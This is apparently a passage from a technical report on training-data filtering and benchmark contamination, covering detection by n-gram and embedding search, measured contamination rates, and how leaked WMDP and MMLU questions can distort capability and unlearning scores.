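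Evo 2 may still have knowledge of viruses despite the filtering of its training data. The model's own probabilities had almost no correlation with the measured effects of viral mutations (0.034). A linear probe on its activations, with no fine-tuning of the model, reached a correlation of 0.159, about the same as a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

The probe also learned from its own 5,600 training examples. Wei and colleagues ran the same probe on Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model of similar size that never trained on DNA sequences as such. Evo 2's result was 53% better, which puts Llama's at about 0.10, or roughly two thirds of Evo 2's. The rest of Evo 2's result could reflect general biology it learned from other organisms, and without an unfiltered Evo 2 nobody can say how much the filter removed. The signals are also weak. *The Limits of Data Filtering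 in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, calls a correlation of around 0.2 far too low for reliable malicious use.

### What developers disclose

Developers of biological models state fairly clearly which data they exclude from training. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2 excludes the viruses described above and that ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. ESM3-open's developers also measured the effect and found that the model performed substantially worse on viral proteins but little worse elsewhere.

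Developers of language models disclose less. By August 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to EleutherAI, no provider had said how it filtered, how much it removed or exactly what difference the filtering made. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, attributes this to competition and worries about copyright. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes her as saying of the large companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

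*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The paper does not give the filters' criteria or the number of documents they removed.

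To look for an effect, the researchers trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not halved the biology data. The two did about equally well on biology tests, and the researchers concluded that the halving had made no substantial difference. One would expect this from the experiments on learning through repetition, because further exposures add little once a model knows a fact well.

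Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, worries that companies already rely too heavily on filtering. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien warns that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models become more capable. Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's filters, because the models differ in other ways too. Measuring that effect would require a second gpt-oss trained on the unfiltered corpus.

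## Test material in training corpora: kinds, detection and extent

A training corpus can contain a benchmark's questions as well as the knowledge they test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which helped create WMDP, posts the benchmark's questions on Hugging Face. Anyone can read them through CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* page, so a developer who collects web pages for training may collect the questions too. The presence of test items or close equivalents in a model's training data is called contamination, and it can raise a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

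### Five ways to meet a question

Suppose a baking test includes this multiple-choice question: "Which gas, produced by yeast during fermentation, causes bread dough to rise before baking?" The options are nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide and hydrogen. This question, or something close to it, could appear in a model's training data in five ways.

| What the model meets | Example |
|---|---|
| The question with its answer | A quiz site prints the question word for word, then "carbon dioxide" |
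| The question without its answer | Someone posts the question on a forum and nobody replies |
| A semantic duplicate | A workbook asks, "What does yeast give off that makes a loaf swell?" and gives the answer at the back |
| The source paper | The question's writer took the fact from an article on fermentation |
| A copy found during the test | The model searches the web while answering and opens the quiz site |

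Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that earlier access to test material is contamination only if it lets a model reach its score by some route other than the claimed capability. By this rule, the quiz site counts as contamination regardless of what the test claims to measure, because a model could memorise the answer to that one sentence and know nothing else about yeast.

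The forum post is a milder problem because it doesn't give the answer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an early audit of a web corpus, calls a test set unsuitable for evaluating the model if the corpus contains the answers, but notes that questions alone can still cause problems. Questions often spread without answers when researchers quote them as examples. EleutherAI's paper on filtering, for instance, prints one WMDP question from each of the six biology categories and no answers.

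Whether a semantic duplicate counts as contamination depends on the test. If a test is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, a reworded puzzle with a worked solution in the training data undermines it. If a test asks which gas yeast gives off, almost any sentence stating that fact is equivalent to the test item, and models learn facts from such sentences. A reworded copy of a WMDP question with the same four options is contamination, but a textbook passage on the same fact is ordinary knowledge. Many texts fall between the two.

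Angulo and colleagues also class the source paper as contamination. In their example, a private test of clinical genetics draws on published case reports, and a model trained on those reports recalls the diagnosis instead of working it out. WMDP tests only whether a model has the knowledge, and a model that learned it from a paper does have it, so the paper is a legitimate source when researchers measure capability. In unlearning, the model should forget that paper, which is why the biology forget corpus includes the papers behind the questions.

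If a score is meant to show what a model knows, it is invalid when the model finds a copy of the test material on the web. If it is meant to show what the model can do with a search engine, finding an article on fermentation is part of the ability being measured. Finding a quiz site with the answers is not, because a person with a new problem has no answer page to look up.

### Searching for exact copies

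The most common way to detect contamination is to search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, describe a search engine that can do this for very large corpora. It works as follows:

1. Build an index of the corpus, a compressed file that can report how often any string of characters occurs. For 46 terabytes of text this took 50 days on one server.
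2. Cut the test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, with a new string starting at each word.
3. Look up every string in the index.
4. Calculate the share of strings that occur at least once. The question is "dirty" if the share is 80% or more, "clean" if it is below 20% and "suspicious" in between.

The bread question has 91 characters, which gives seven strings. If the quiz site had written "cooking" instead of "baking" at the end, six of the seven would still match, and the search would flag the question at 86%. If it had written "proofing" instead of "fermentation", none would match, because all seven strings contain that word, and the search would count the question as clean even though the quiz site gives its answer.

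*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on translated training data, points out that translation defeats the search in the same way. Its own cleaning tool would also leave in a test question that ten websites had copied, because it removes a document only if the matching n-grams occur fewer than ten times in the corpus, presumably to spare common phrases.

N-gram searches also produce false alarms, especially for short questions. One common-sense test asks, "Where do you buy vegetables?", and Xu and colleagues found the same sentence in an unrelated page of dialogue. They search only for the question, so they had a language model read the matching documents to see whether the answer was there too. In DCLM, a large open web corpus, about 85% of the dirty questions came with the right answer, mostly in the benchmark's own format. In a Common Crawl snapshot from early 2025, the figure was 64%. (Common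 Crawl is a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web.)

### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can find reworded copies of test questions. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers compute the cosine similarity between each test question and every training passage, then examine the closest pairs.

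The method requires a lot of computation. Embedding 260 gigabytes of text for a study of the open model Olmo 3 took about two days on eight high-end processors. At that rate, embedding DCLM, which is about 17 terabytes, would take more than four months. Xu and colleagues indexed DCLM for exact search in under two weeks on one server.

Two questions can also be similar without being equivalent. "Why does dough rise?" and "Why does dough collapse?" are close in wording and subject, but they have different answers. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) tested ways of cleaning 1.7 million training items used for reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed everything above a similarity of 0.80, 88% of the removed items they checked should have stayed. A stricter threshold would spare more good data but miss more duplicates. The researchers recommend having a language model judge doubtful pairs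 one at a time. A long page that contains only one test question can also go undetected, since its embedding mostly reflects the rest of the page.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the training data for its model, Soofi S, contained paraphrased material from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout the last stage of training and seen no sudden jump, because the diluted paraphrases raised the GPQA score slowly, as real learning would. Outsiders discovered the contamination by reading the published dataset.

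### Canary strings and dates

Benchmark creators can make their test files easier to find in training data by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes two uses for it. Model developers can discard any document that contains the string, and if a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. But canaries protect a benchmark only if model developers look for them, and someone who copies a question into a blog post will usually omit the canary. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the test, because models don't retain most strings that appear only a few times in their training data.

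Chen and colleagues also describe stronger protections, such as encrypting the test or keeping its answers private. These work best when they are in place from the start, but WMDP's questions and answers have been public since 2024.

Finding test material by matching n-grams or embeddings requires access to the training corpus. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, call this white-box detection. Most leading developers don't publish their training data, but outsiders can still compare dates, because a corpus completed before a benchmark's release can't contain copies of the published benchmark.

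A training cutoff earlier than the benchmark's release does not rule out source papers or semantic duplicates in the corpus, since these may be much older than the test. Some benchmarks, such as MMLU, also reuse questions that were already on the web. A stated cutoff may apply only to pretraining, while the fine-tuning data are newer. If the corpus is newer than the benchmark, comparing dates shows only that the corpus could contain copies.

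### Measured rates

Xu and colleagues also run a public monitor, Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. It reports the share of dirty questions in each benchmark, usually from a sample of 1,000 questions when the test is large. The table gives some of its figures as of August 2026. The Pile is an older open corpus with text up to 2020, and DCLM has text up to 2022. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MGSM takes its problems from GSM8K.

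| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM | Common Crawl 2025-18 | Common Crawl 2025-21 | Common Crawl 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 28.4% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| MGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

More than a quarter of the MMLU questions appear in DCLM, and most of them probably appear there with their answers. The rate is higher than in any single crawl snapshot because DCLM draws on about a decade of crawls. GPQA is much less contaminated, with a rate of no more than 2.7% anywhere in the monitor.

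The contaminated share of GSM8K rose from 0.7% in one crawl snapshot to 74.2% in the next, 2025-21, then fell to 7.3% in the following one. MGSM's share rose and fell with it, which suggests that the 2025-21 snapshot happened to include a few pages that reproduce most of the test. A model's exposure to GSM8K can therefore depend on whether its developer used that snapshot.

The measured rate also depends on how researchers search. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found overlap for 12.4% of HellaSwag, which Infini-gram mini rates as almost completely clean. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) flags any test item that shares a run of 13 tokens with a corpus. By this rule, matches for MMLU and two other tests were most common in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, but these were overlapping passages of text rather than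 leaked answers.

OpenAI had run into the same problem with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that researchers checked flagged items from three datasets and found the source texts in the training data, but not the questions and answers. Some flagged items in a word puzzle test were palindromes such as "kayak", which are their own solutions.

The share of a corpus that is contaminated is easy to confuse with the share of a test that has leaked into it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search of all the training data for a new family of open models. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any matches, the contamination rate was 0.01% or lower. Contamination at that rate may still include much of a benchmark, because a thousand questions take up almost no room in a corpus of billions of documents. The contamination rate matters for deciding what to delete, but interpreting a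 score requires knowing how much of the test has leaked.

K2-Horizon's developers removed 197,149 matches, but only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. A corpus described as decontaminated may therefore still contain questions from other benchmarks.

### Copies of WMDP

The monitor's main table has no row for WMDP, and nobody appears to have published a count of WMDP questions in The Pile, Dolma, DCLM, FineWeb or recent Common Crawl snapshots. Corpora older than the benchmark cannot contain exact copies of its questions. CAIS dates the WMDP paper to 5 March 2024 and the latest version of the question set to 27 April 2024. The Pile, DCLM and the first version of Dolma, which came out in 2023, are all older than that. FineWeb's maintainers have kept adding new snapshots, so whether it could contain copies depends on the version.

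The dates also limit how much EleutherAI's filter could have lowered scores just by removing leaked WMDP questions. The main stage of pretraining used DCLM, which is too old to contain them, so leaked copies could have appeared only in the much shorter final stage.

Newer corpora may contain the test questions. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), most of that model's pretraining data came from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from late 2024. By then the questions had been public for months, and papers and code repositories had begun to quote them. It is not known whether any copies survived the later filtering.

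It would be easy to replace the current guess with an exact count, because the monitor accepts any public dataset on Hugging Face, including WMDP. The count would cover only the corpora in the index and would miss reworded questions.

### Reworded problems in Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates of test questions in the training data, which they call soft contamination. They chose Olmo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They embedded all the data from the later training stages and 1% of the pretraining data, and compared them with four reasoning tests. A language model then judged whether the closest passages were duplicates. Their broad definition of a duplicate includes any training example that poses the same task, poses a more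 general version of it or supplies the key idea for solving it.

The results varied a great deal:

- All the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate.
- So did 76% of a set of competitive programming problems from the site CodeForces.
- At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in the data word for word. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.
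- MuSR, which asks questions about stories such as murder mysteries, had no duplicates at all.

The MBPP result is solid, because the judge accepted about 40% of the close matches that it sampled, far more than its errors could explain. The CodeForces figure is shakier, because one false match among a hundred candidates is enough to count a problem as contaminated. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as different, and a stronger model then rechecked what it had accepted. If just 1.4% of unrelated pairs passed both checks, and the errors were independent, the share of problems with at least one false match would be

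1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%.

But the judge also missed many real duplicates, and the researchers searched only a small part of the pretraining data, so they regard their figures as underestimates.

Standard cleaning methods would have removed very few of these duplicates. The researchers applied several developers' published methods to the pairs they had found. The best one, OpenAI's search for matching 50-character strings, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the methods together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

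To find out whether duplicates matter, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in a test, with worked solutions by a stronger model, then tested it on both halves. The table shows the most effective kind of rewording for each test.

| Test | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded copies: trained half | Reworded copies: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
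| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had never seen as on those it had trained on, so it was not just memorising answers. Training on passages that were similar but not duplicates barely changed the score. The score on a separate set of detective puzzles also stayed flat, and Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the model had learned how to do MuSR rather than how to reason in general. The puzzles are weak evidence for this, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them before and after training, and they may be too hard for it. MBPP doesn't fit the pattern, because training on reworded copies of its exercises also raised the score on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary learning.

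The researchers then tried a dose they considered realistic, based on their estimate that 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They mixed four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. On the other 125 questions, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, some of the gap arose because the uncontaminated version got worse as training went on. The dose is also debatable because the researchers derived it from elementary programming exercises, which are very common, and applied it to a test with no duplicates in Olmo's data. The experiment shows that soft contamination could raise a MuSR score, but not that it has raised Olmo's.

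The result may not carry over to WMDP, which mostly asks for facts. A model that learns to solve murder mysteries gets better at new ones, but it can seldom work out one fact about a virus from another. Training on reworded WMDP questions could still teach a model habits that fit the test's style, such as preferring long answers.

### Answers found during the test

Even if its training corpus is clean, a model that can search the web may find test material while it is being tested. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied models that search the web over many steps before they answer. They distinguish search results that point to a benchmark's files or to exam sites, pages that contain the question or its source passage but not the answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. They detect these by checking web addresses,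 measuring the longest stretch of text a page shares with the question, and having a language model check for the answer.

Most of the tests used an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and six sets of medical questions. The agent often found the answers to the oldest and most widely copied sets. It opened a page with the answer for 507 of the 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on medical entrance exams. When it opened such a page but no page with the question's text alone, it got 97.5% right. A commercial system, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam-based test.

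The researchers report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. That figure comes from 149 biology and medicine questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The agent got 37 of them right (24.8%), compared with 16 of the 77 for which it showed no sign of contamination (20.8%). This gap could easily be due to chance. The agent found the full answer to only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers can have raised its score by at most two percentage points.

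Researchers usually give WMDP to a model without web access, so it cannot look up the answers during the test. If they gave an unlearned model a search tool, for example to see whether searching restores the missing knowledge, it might open the Hugging Face page that lists the questions and answers, and score well without finding any of the underlying biology. Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark's developers cannot certify in advance that this won't happen, because it depends on the model, the tools and the particular run. The evaluator would have to block the pages that contain the test, log the pages the model opened, and report both the blocking and the log with the score.

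## How contamination distorts measures of capability and unlearning

A model that has memorised some of a test's answers scores higher than its knowledge warrants. Memorised answers can inflate the score before unlearning, the score afterwards, or both, so the drop in score can overstate or understate how much knowledge was removed.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 four-choice questions, and a model has memorised the answers to 20 of them from copies in its training data. It knows 32 (40%) of the other 80 answers. It guesses on the remaining 48 questions and gets 12 right. Its score is 20 + 32 + 12 = 64%.

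Suppose that researchers could erase the memorised answers and the knowledge separately. If they erased only the memorised answers, the model would have to answer the 20 leaked questions like any others. It would know 40 of the 100 answers and guess 15 more correctly, scoring 55% with all its knowledge intact. If they erased only the knowledge, it would keep the 20 memorised answers and guess 20 of the other 80 correctly, scoring 40%. If they erased both, it would score 25%.

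| | Whole test | 20 leaked questions | 80 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 100% | 55% |
| Memorised answers erased | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Knowledge erased | 40% | 100% | 25% |
| Both erased | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The model gets a question wrong only if it has not memorised the answer, does not know it and guesses badly. If m is the share of answers it has memorised and k the share it knows, its expected score is therefore

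s = 1 − 0.75 × (1 − m) × (1 − k).

Different combinations of m and k can give the same score. A model that lost all its memorised answers and half its knowledge would also score 40%. One that kept every memorised answer and lost three eighths of its knowledge would score 55%. The size of a drop does not show how much memorisation and how much knowledge a method removed. Separate scores for the leaked questions and the others would show this.

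The example assumes that the model guesses at random when it doesn't know an answer, always gets memorised questions right, and without the leak would know the same share of the leaked answers as of the others. If it would have known all 20 anyway, erasing the memorised copies would leave the score at 64%. If it would have known none, the score would fall to 49%. The example also assumes that a leaked question helps only with its own answer. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of the MuSR questions raised scores on the other half just as much. If the same happened here, scores on the 80 "clean" questions would be inflated too.

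### An inflated starting score

If unlearning lowered the example model's score from 64% to 25%, researchers would report a fall of 39 points. On a test with no leaked questions, the fall would be 30 points. The extra nine points cancel when researchers compare two methods on the same model, as long as both methods erase the memorised answers.

Two models with the same WMDP score after unlearning may not have lost the same amount of knowledge. Hu and colleagues point out that WMDP scoring assumes the model got the tested knowledge from the forget corpus. The model could also have memorised answers from a leaked quiz page, and an unlearning method trained on scientific articles might leave those answers untouched. Suppose one method erases all the knowledge but none of the memorised answers, another erases all the memorised answers but only half the knowledge, and both models score 40%. The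 scores are equal even though only the second model still knows some of the subject.

Comparing different models does not cancel the error either. A stronger model would have got more of the leaked questions right without help, so it gains less from them. With 20% of the answers memorised, a model that knows 40% of the subject scores 64% instead of 55%, while one that knows 80% scores 88% instead of 85%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24.

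Exact copies of the questions in training data cannot have inflated most published unlearning results on WMDP, because Zephyr-7B, the usual test model, is older than the questions. Newer models, including Qwen3-32B and the commercial models whose developers still report WMDP scores, could have been trained on such copies. The inflation is probably small for the strongest of these models, because they would answer most of the questions correctly anyway.

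### A filter that also deletes the test

A filter designed to remove hazardous biology will probably also delete pages that reproduce WMDP's biology questions, since they contain the same technical terms. In the example, the unfiltered model would score 64% and the filtered one 25%, but nine points of that 39-point drop would come from removing the leaked questions rather than knowledge of the subject. A filter that deleted only the copied questions would lower the score to 55% without removing any knowledge. Conversely, if a filter removed the textbooks but missed the quiz pages, the model's score of 40% would overstate its knowledge.

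The error cancels when researchers compare two filters that both delete the copies. It also disappears if they remove the copies from the unfiltered corpus before training the comparison model.

EleutherAI's comparison of filtered and unfiltered models is almost free of this problem, because only the short final stage of training could have contained leaked copies. Half the text in that stage came from the same old corpus as the main stage, and another sixth came from Flan, which EleutherAI describes as decontaminated.

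Anthropic's filtering experiment, which lowered accuracy on WMDP by 2.9 points, is harder to judge. By the formula above, removing leaked answers from the training data could explain the whole drop if the unfiltered model had memorised only about 4% of the benchmark's answers. Nothing suggests that this happened, but outsiders cannot check because the corpus is private.

### Relearning the quiz answers

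Suppose that unlearning lowered the example model's score to 25% by hiding both the memorised answers and the knowledge, and that brief further training brought back only the memorised answers. The score would rise to 40%, and researchers might conclude that the model had recovered over a third of what it lost. They would be right that its weights still held information, but the training would have recovered only the answers to 20 benchmark questions, which are of little use to an attacker.

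A retrained control corrects for contamination only if its training data contained the same leaked questions. That control would score 40% before any relearning, so an unlearned model that climbed to 40% would only match it. A control trained without the leaked questions would score 25%, and researchers would mistake the 15-point difference for surviving knowledge. When two unlearned versions of the same model are compared, the error cancels if both methods hid the memorised answers equally well.

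The experiment in which an RMU model recovered 94% of its lost accuracy used Zephyr-7B, so leaked WMDP questions cannot explain it.

### A contaminated check on general ability

Contamination in MMLU can hide some of the damage that unlearning does to other abilities. Suppose the example test measures general knowledge, and unlearning destroys half of that knowledge but leaves the memorised answers. The score would fall from 55% to 40% on a clean test but from 64% to 52% on the contaminated one, a drop of 12 points instead of 15, because the model still answers the memorised fifth of the questions correctly.

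At realistic contamination rates, the effect on the average score is modest. Even if a model had memorised a quarter of MMLU, a true loss of four points would appear as three. The effect may be larger in individual subjects. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes an educational website that reproduces a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. A test of neighbouring knowledge that relied on one such subject could miss most of the damage from unlearning.

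Contamination can also exaggerate the damage. A method that erased only the memorised answers would lower the score from 64% to 55%, although the model had lost no general ability. Two methods applied to the same model are still ranked correctly if both leave the memorised answers intact, since contamination shrinks both measured losses by the same proportion. The ranking can be wrong if only one method disturbs those answers.

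### How quickly models forget test questions

These errors matter only if models remember leaked questions until the end of training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) planted questions and correct answers from seven benchmarks in the training data of small models. They held back another 10,000 questions for comparison. They also removed near-duplicates, because they found that all the commonly used benchmarks contain questions that repeat or answer one another.

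The first models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla recommended.

| Model size | Questions not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million weights | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion weights | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the larger models' accuracy by more than 15 points. But more training weakens the effect, and developers now often train models on ten or more times the Chinchilla amount. With the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount and had no measurable effect at 15 times.

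Forgetting explains the difference. The researchers planted questions only between the first and second Chinchilla amounts, then kept training on new text. After one more Chinchilla amount, the model still did better on the planted questions, but after five more the advantage had disappeared, even for questions planted 144 times. When they trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, the advantage levelled off above zero.

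They also tested a larger model by inserting four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, about two points of that gain were left.

Part of the cause is weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The share of an early update that directly survives is

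(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ),

where γ is the learning rate at each later step and λ is the weight decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% would survive 100,000 steps. By this measure, the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training and the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's had decayed to almost nothing by the end. In the experiments, models forgot faster than the formula predicts. The formula is only a rough guide, because early data also influence the course of later training.

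*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on about seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies spread through training raised accuracy by about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. When the 144 copies appeared only early in training, their effect was smaller but still detectable at the end, so the effect of heavy contamination may never quite disappear.

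These gains apply only to the planted questions. If a fifth of a test had leaked, the score on the whole test would rise by a fifth of the gain, or 0.2 points for four copies and about four points for 144. The nine-point inflation in the worked example would occur only if the model remembered every leaked answer, so it is near the upper end of what these experiments would produce.

Bordt and colleagues planted only exact copies, and they studied only pretraining, in models of up to seven billion weights. A model has less chance to forget material that leaks in during fine-tuning, which comes last and often passes over a small dataset several times.

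### Planted text in Hubble

The Hubble models, which were used to test SHRED, were also trained on planted benchmark questions. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models of one and eight billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They randomly chose how often each planted item appeared, from never to 256 times, so an item's difficulty cannot explain why a model remembers it.

Some test questions left a trace after a single copy. For the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens retained less than models trained on 100 billion, and larger models retained more. When the researchers planted the text only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain it. When they planted it only in the last quarter, the model retained more than when they spread the copies throughout training.

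Memorising some of a test's questions did not make the models better at the rest. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences, models did worse on the twin of a memorised question than on questions unrelated to any they had seen. When the test's format differed from that of the planted copies, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of copies rose.

Wei and colleagues then used the models to test unlearning, with matching models that had never seen the planted text as controls. They took passages from little-known books and made-up biographies that had each appeared 256 times in the training data, and tried to make an eight-billion-parameter model forget half of them while keeping the other half. An ideal method would reduce the model's memory of the first half to the control's level and leave everything else unchanged. All three methods they tried,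 including RMU, moved the model towards the control on the targeted text, but also damaged its memory of the other half and its performance on similar text it had never seen.

This suggests that these methods cannot perform the separate erasures in the worked example. A method that targets hazardous knowledge would probably also disturb memorised answers to similar questions, so a fall in the score would reflect both effects. This is an inference, because the unlearning tests used books and biographies, not the planted benchmark questions.

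### Deliberate leakage in Gaperon

Gaperon is a family of French and English models from the French research institute Inria. Godey and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a developer cheated, so they trained special versions on benchmark test questions in the last stage of pretraining. The questions made up 8% to 75% of the text in that stage. At the higher levels, training repeated them hundreds of times.

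The gains were smaller than the researchers expected. The eight-billion-weight model's MMLU score rose from 52.0% to 64.9%, and the 24-billion-weight model's from 52.2% to 79.8%. The researchers suggest that the ordinary text in the mix kept the models from memorising everything. They had also shuffled the answer options in the planted questions, which would have made it harder to memorise the letter of the correct answer. When they raised the share of planted questions above 75%, the models memorised the questions, but their scores collapsed if the test's formatting differed even slightly.

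Training on the leaked tests also improved some scores on tests that had not leaked. On CareQA, a medical test, the smaller model's score rose from 39.4% to 56.3% when test questions made up 16% of the training mix. Its scores on three other held-out tests changed by less than four points. The model may have learned some medicine from the leaked questions, or become more used to multiple-choice tests. In either case, part of the rise on a leaked test would come from something other than memorised answers, so subtracting the whole rise would overcorrect.

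The Gaperon team also studied how contamination enters a corpus unintentionally. They hid 35 benchmark questions among about 100,000 web documents and scored everything with the automatic filters that developers use to select high-quality text. The filter behind DCLM, the corpus EleutherAI used, ranked every MMLU and school mathematics question in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data.

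### What carries over to WMDP

None of these studies reports results for WMDP. They show that a few early copies leave little trace in a small model trained on a lot of text, and that numerous or late copies can add many points to a score. The effect on WMDP scores depends on unpublished facts, such as the number of copies in each corpus and when in training they appeared.

WMDP's questions have circulated only since 2024, so they probably appear far less often in training data than MMLU's, many of which came from older web pages. Quality filters would probably favour a page of WMDP questions and answers, as they do MMLU's. If a developer's fine-tuning data contained the questions, they could affect the score much more than stray copies on the web would.

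### Remedies and what they cost

Questions written after a model's data cutoff cannot have leaked into its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that developers continually refresh, or that draw random questions from a growing pool. But replacing WMDP's biology section at the original $55 a question would cost about $70,000 each time, and experts and lawyers would have to check every new question for sensitive content. Publishing the new questions would let them leak into later training data and would add to the public material closely related to hazardous knowledge. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so researchers would need to run both sets on a model whose training data predates both.

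Keeping questions private avoids repeated publication and lets them cover material closer to the real hazard than public questions can. But outsiders cannot inspect them, so a private set could contain as many shortcut questions as WMDP without anyone noticing for years. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to the developer's servers. The set is likely to be small, like the 122 private questions that accompanied WMDP, so it would miss modest effects.

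A cheaper approach is to reword the existing questions. A model that had memorised the exact wording would score lower on the reworded version, as Hubble's results across formats suggest. A steady score does not rule out contamination, because a model can also benefit from leaked copies in other words. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model of 13 billion weights gained more than 20 points after training on rephrased questions. For sensitive questions, an expert also has to confirm that each new wording keeps the same answer and reveals nothing more dangerous. Using a commercial language model for the rewriting would pass the questions to another company.

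Cloze scoring hides the list of options and requires no new sensitive text. It prevents a model from gaining by memorising only the letter of the right answer. It does not help if the model has memorised the answer's wording, and the large gains in the table above came from tests scored in a similar way, by the probability of each possible answer. On WMDP, cloze scoring also shortens the test and narrows the range of scores.

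Open training corpora would let anyone count the leaked test questions, but developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their data private. A developer that filters out hazardous documents also has a safety reason not to publish what it removed. Developers could instead search their own corpora and publish only the counts. If the test questions are private, their owner could give the developer hashes, codes that allow matching without revealing the text, though these would find only exact copies. Developers also have little incentive to look for leaked questions. The Gaperon team decided not to decontaminate its corpus, partly because it would be comparing its models with others whose developers had not decontaminated theirs.

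Reporting separate scores for leaked and clean questions has the fewest drawbacks, since WMDP's public questions are already online and listing the leaked ones adds no danger. But a model may score higher on leaked questions because they are easier. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, and its seven-billion-weight version scored 6.2 points higher on those questions than on the rest. All ten models they tested did better on the same questions, although their training data differed, which suggests the questions are easier. Even if leakage explained the whole gap, it would have raised OLMo-2's overall score by only about 1.5 points (0.24 × 6.2).

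WMDP, unlike MMLU, gives researchers a way to separate the effects of difficulty and leakage. Zephyr-7B cannot have trained on exact copies of the questions, so any gap between its scores on leaked and unleaked questions must have another cause, such as difficulty. Researchers could subtract that gap from a newer model's gap. The correction would be rough, because the difference in difficulty may not be the same for both models. If a fifth of the biology questions had leaked, the score on those 255 questions would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the method could detect heavy contamination but not a few leaked questions.
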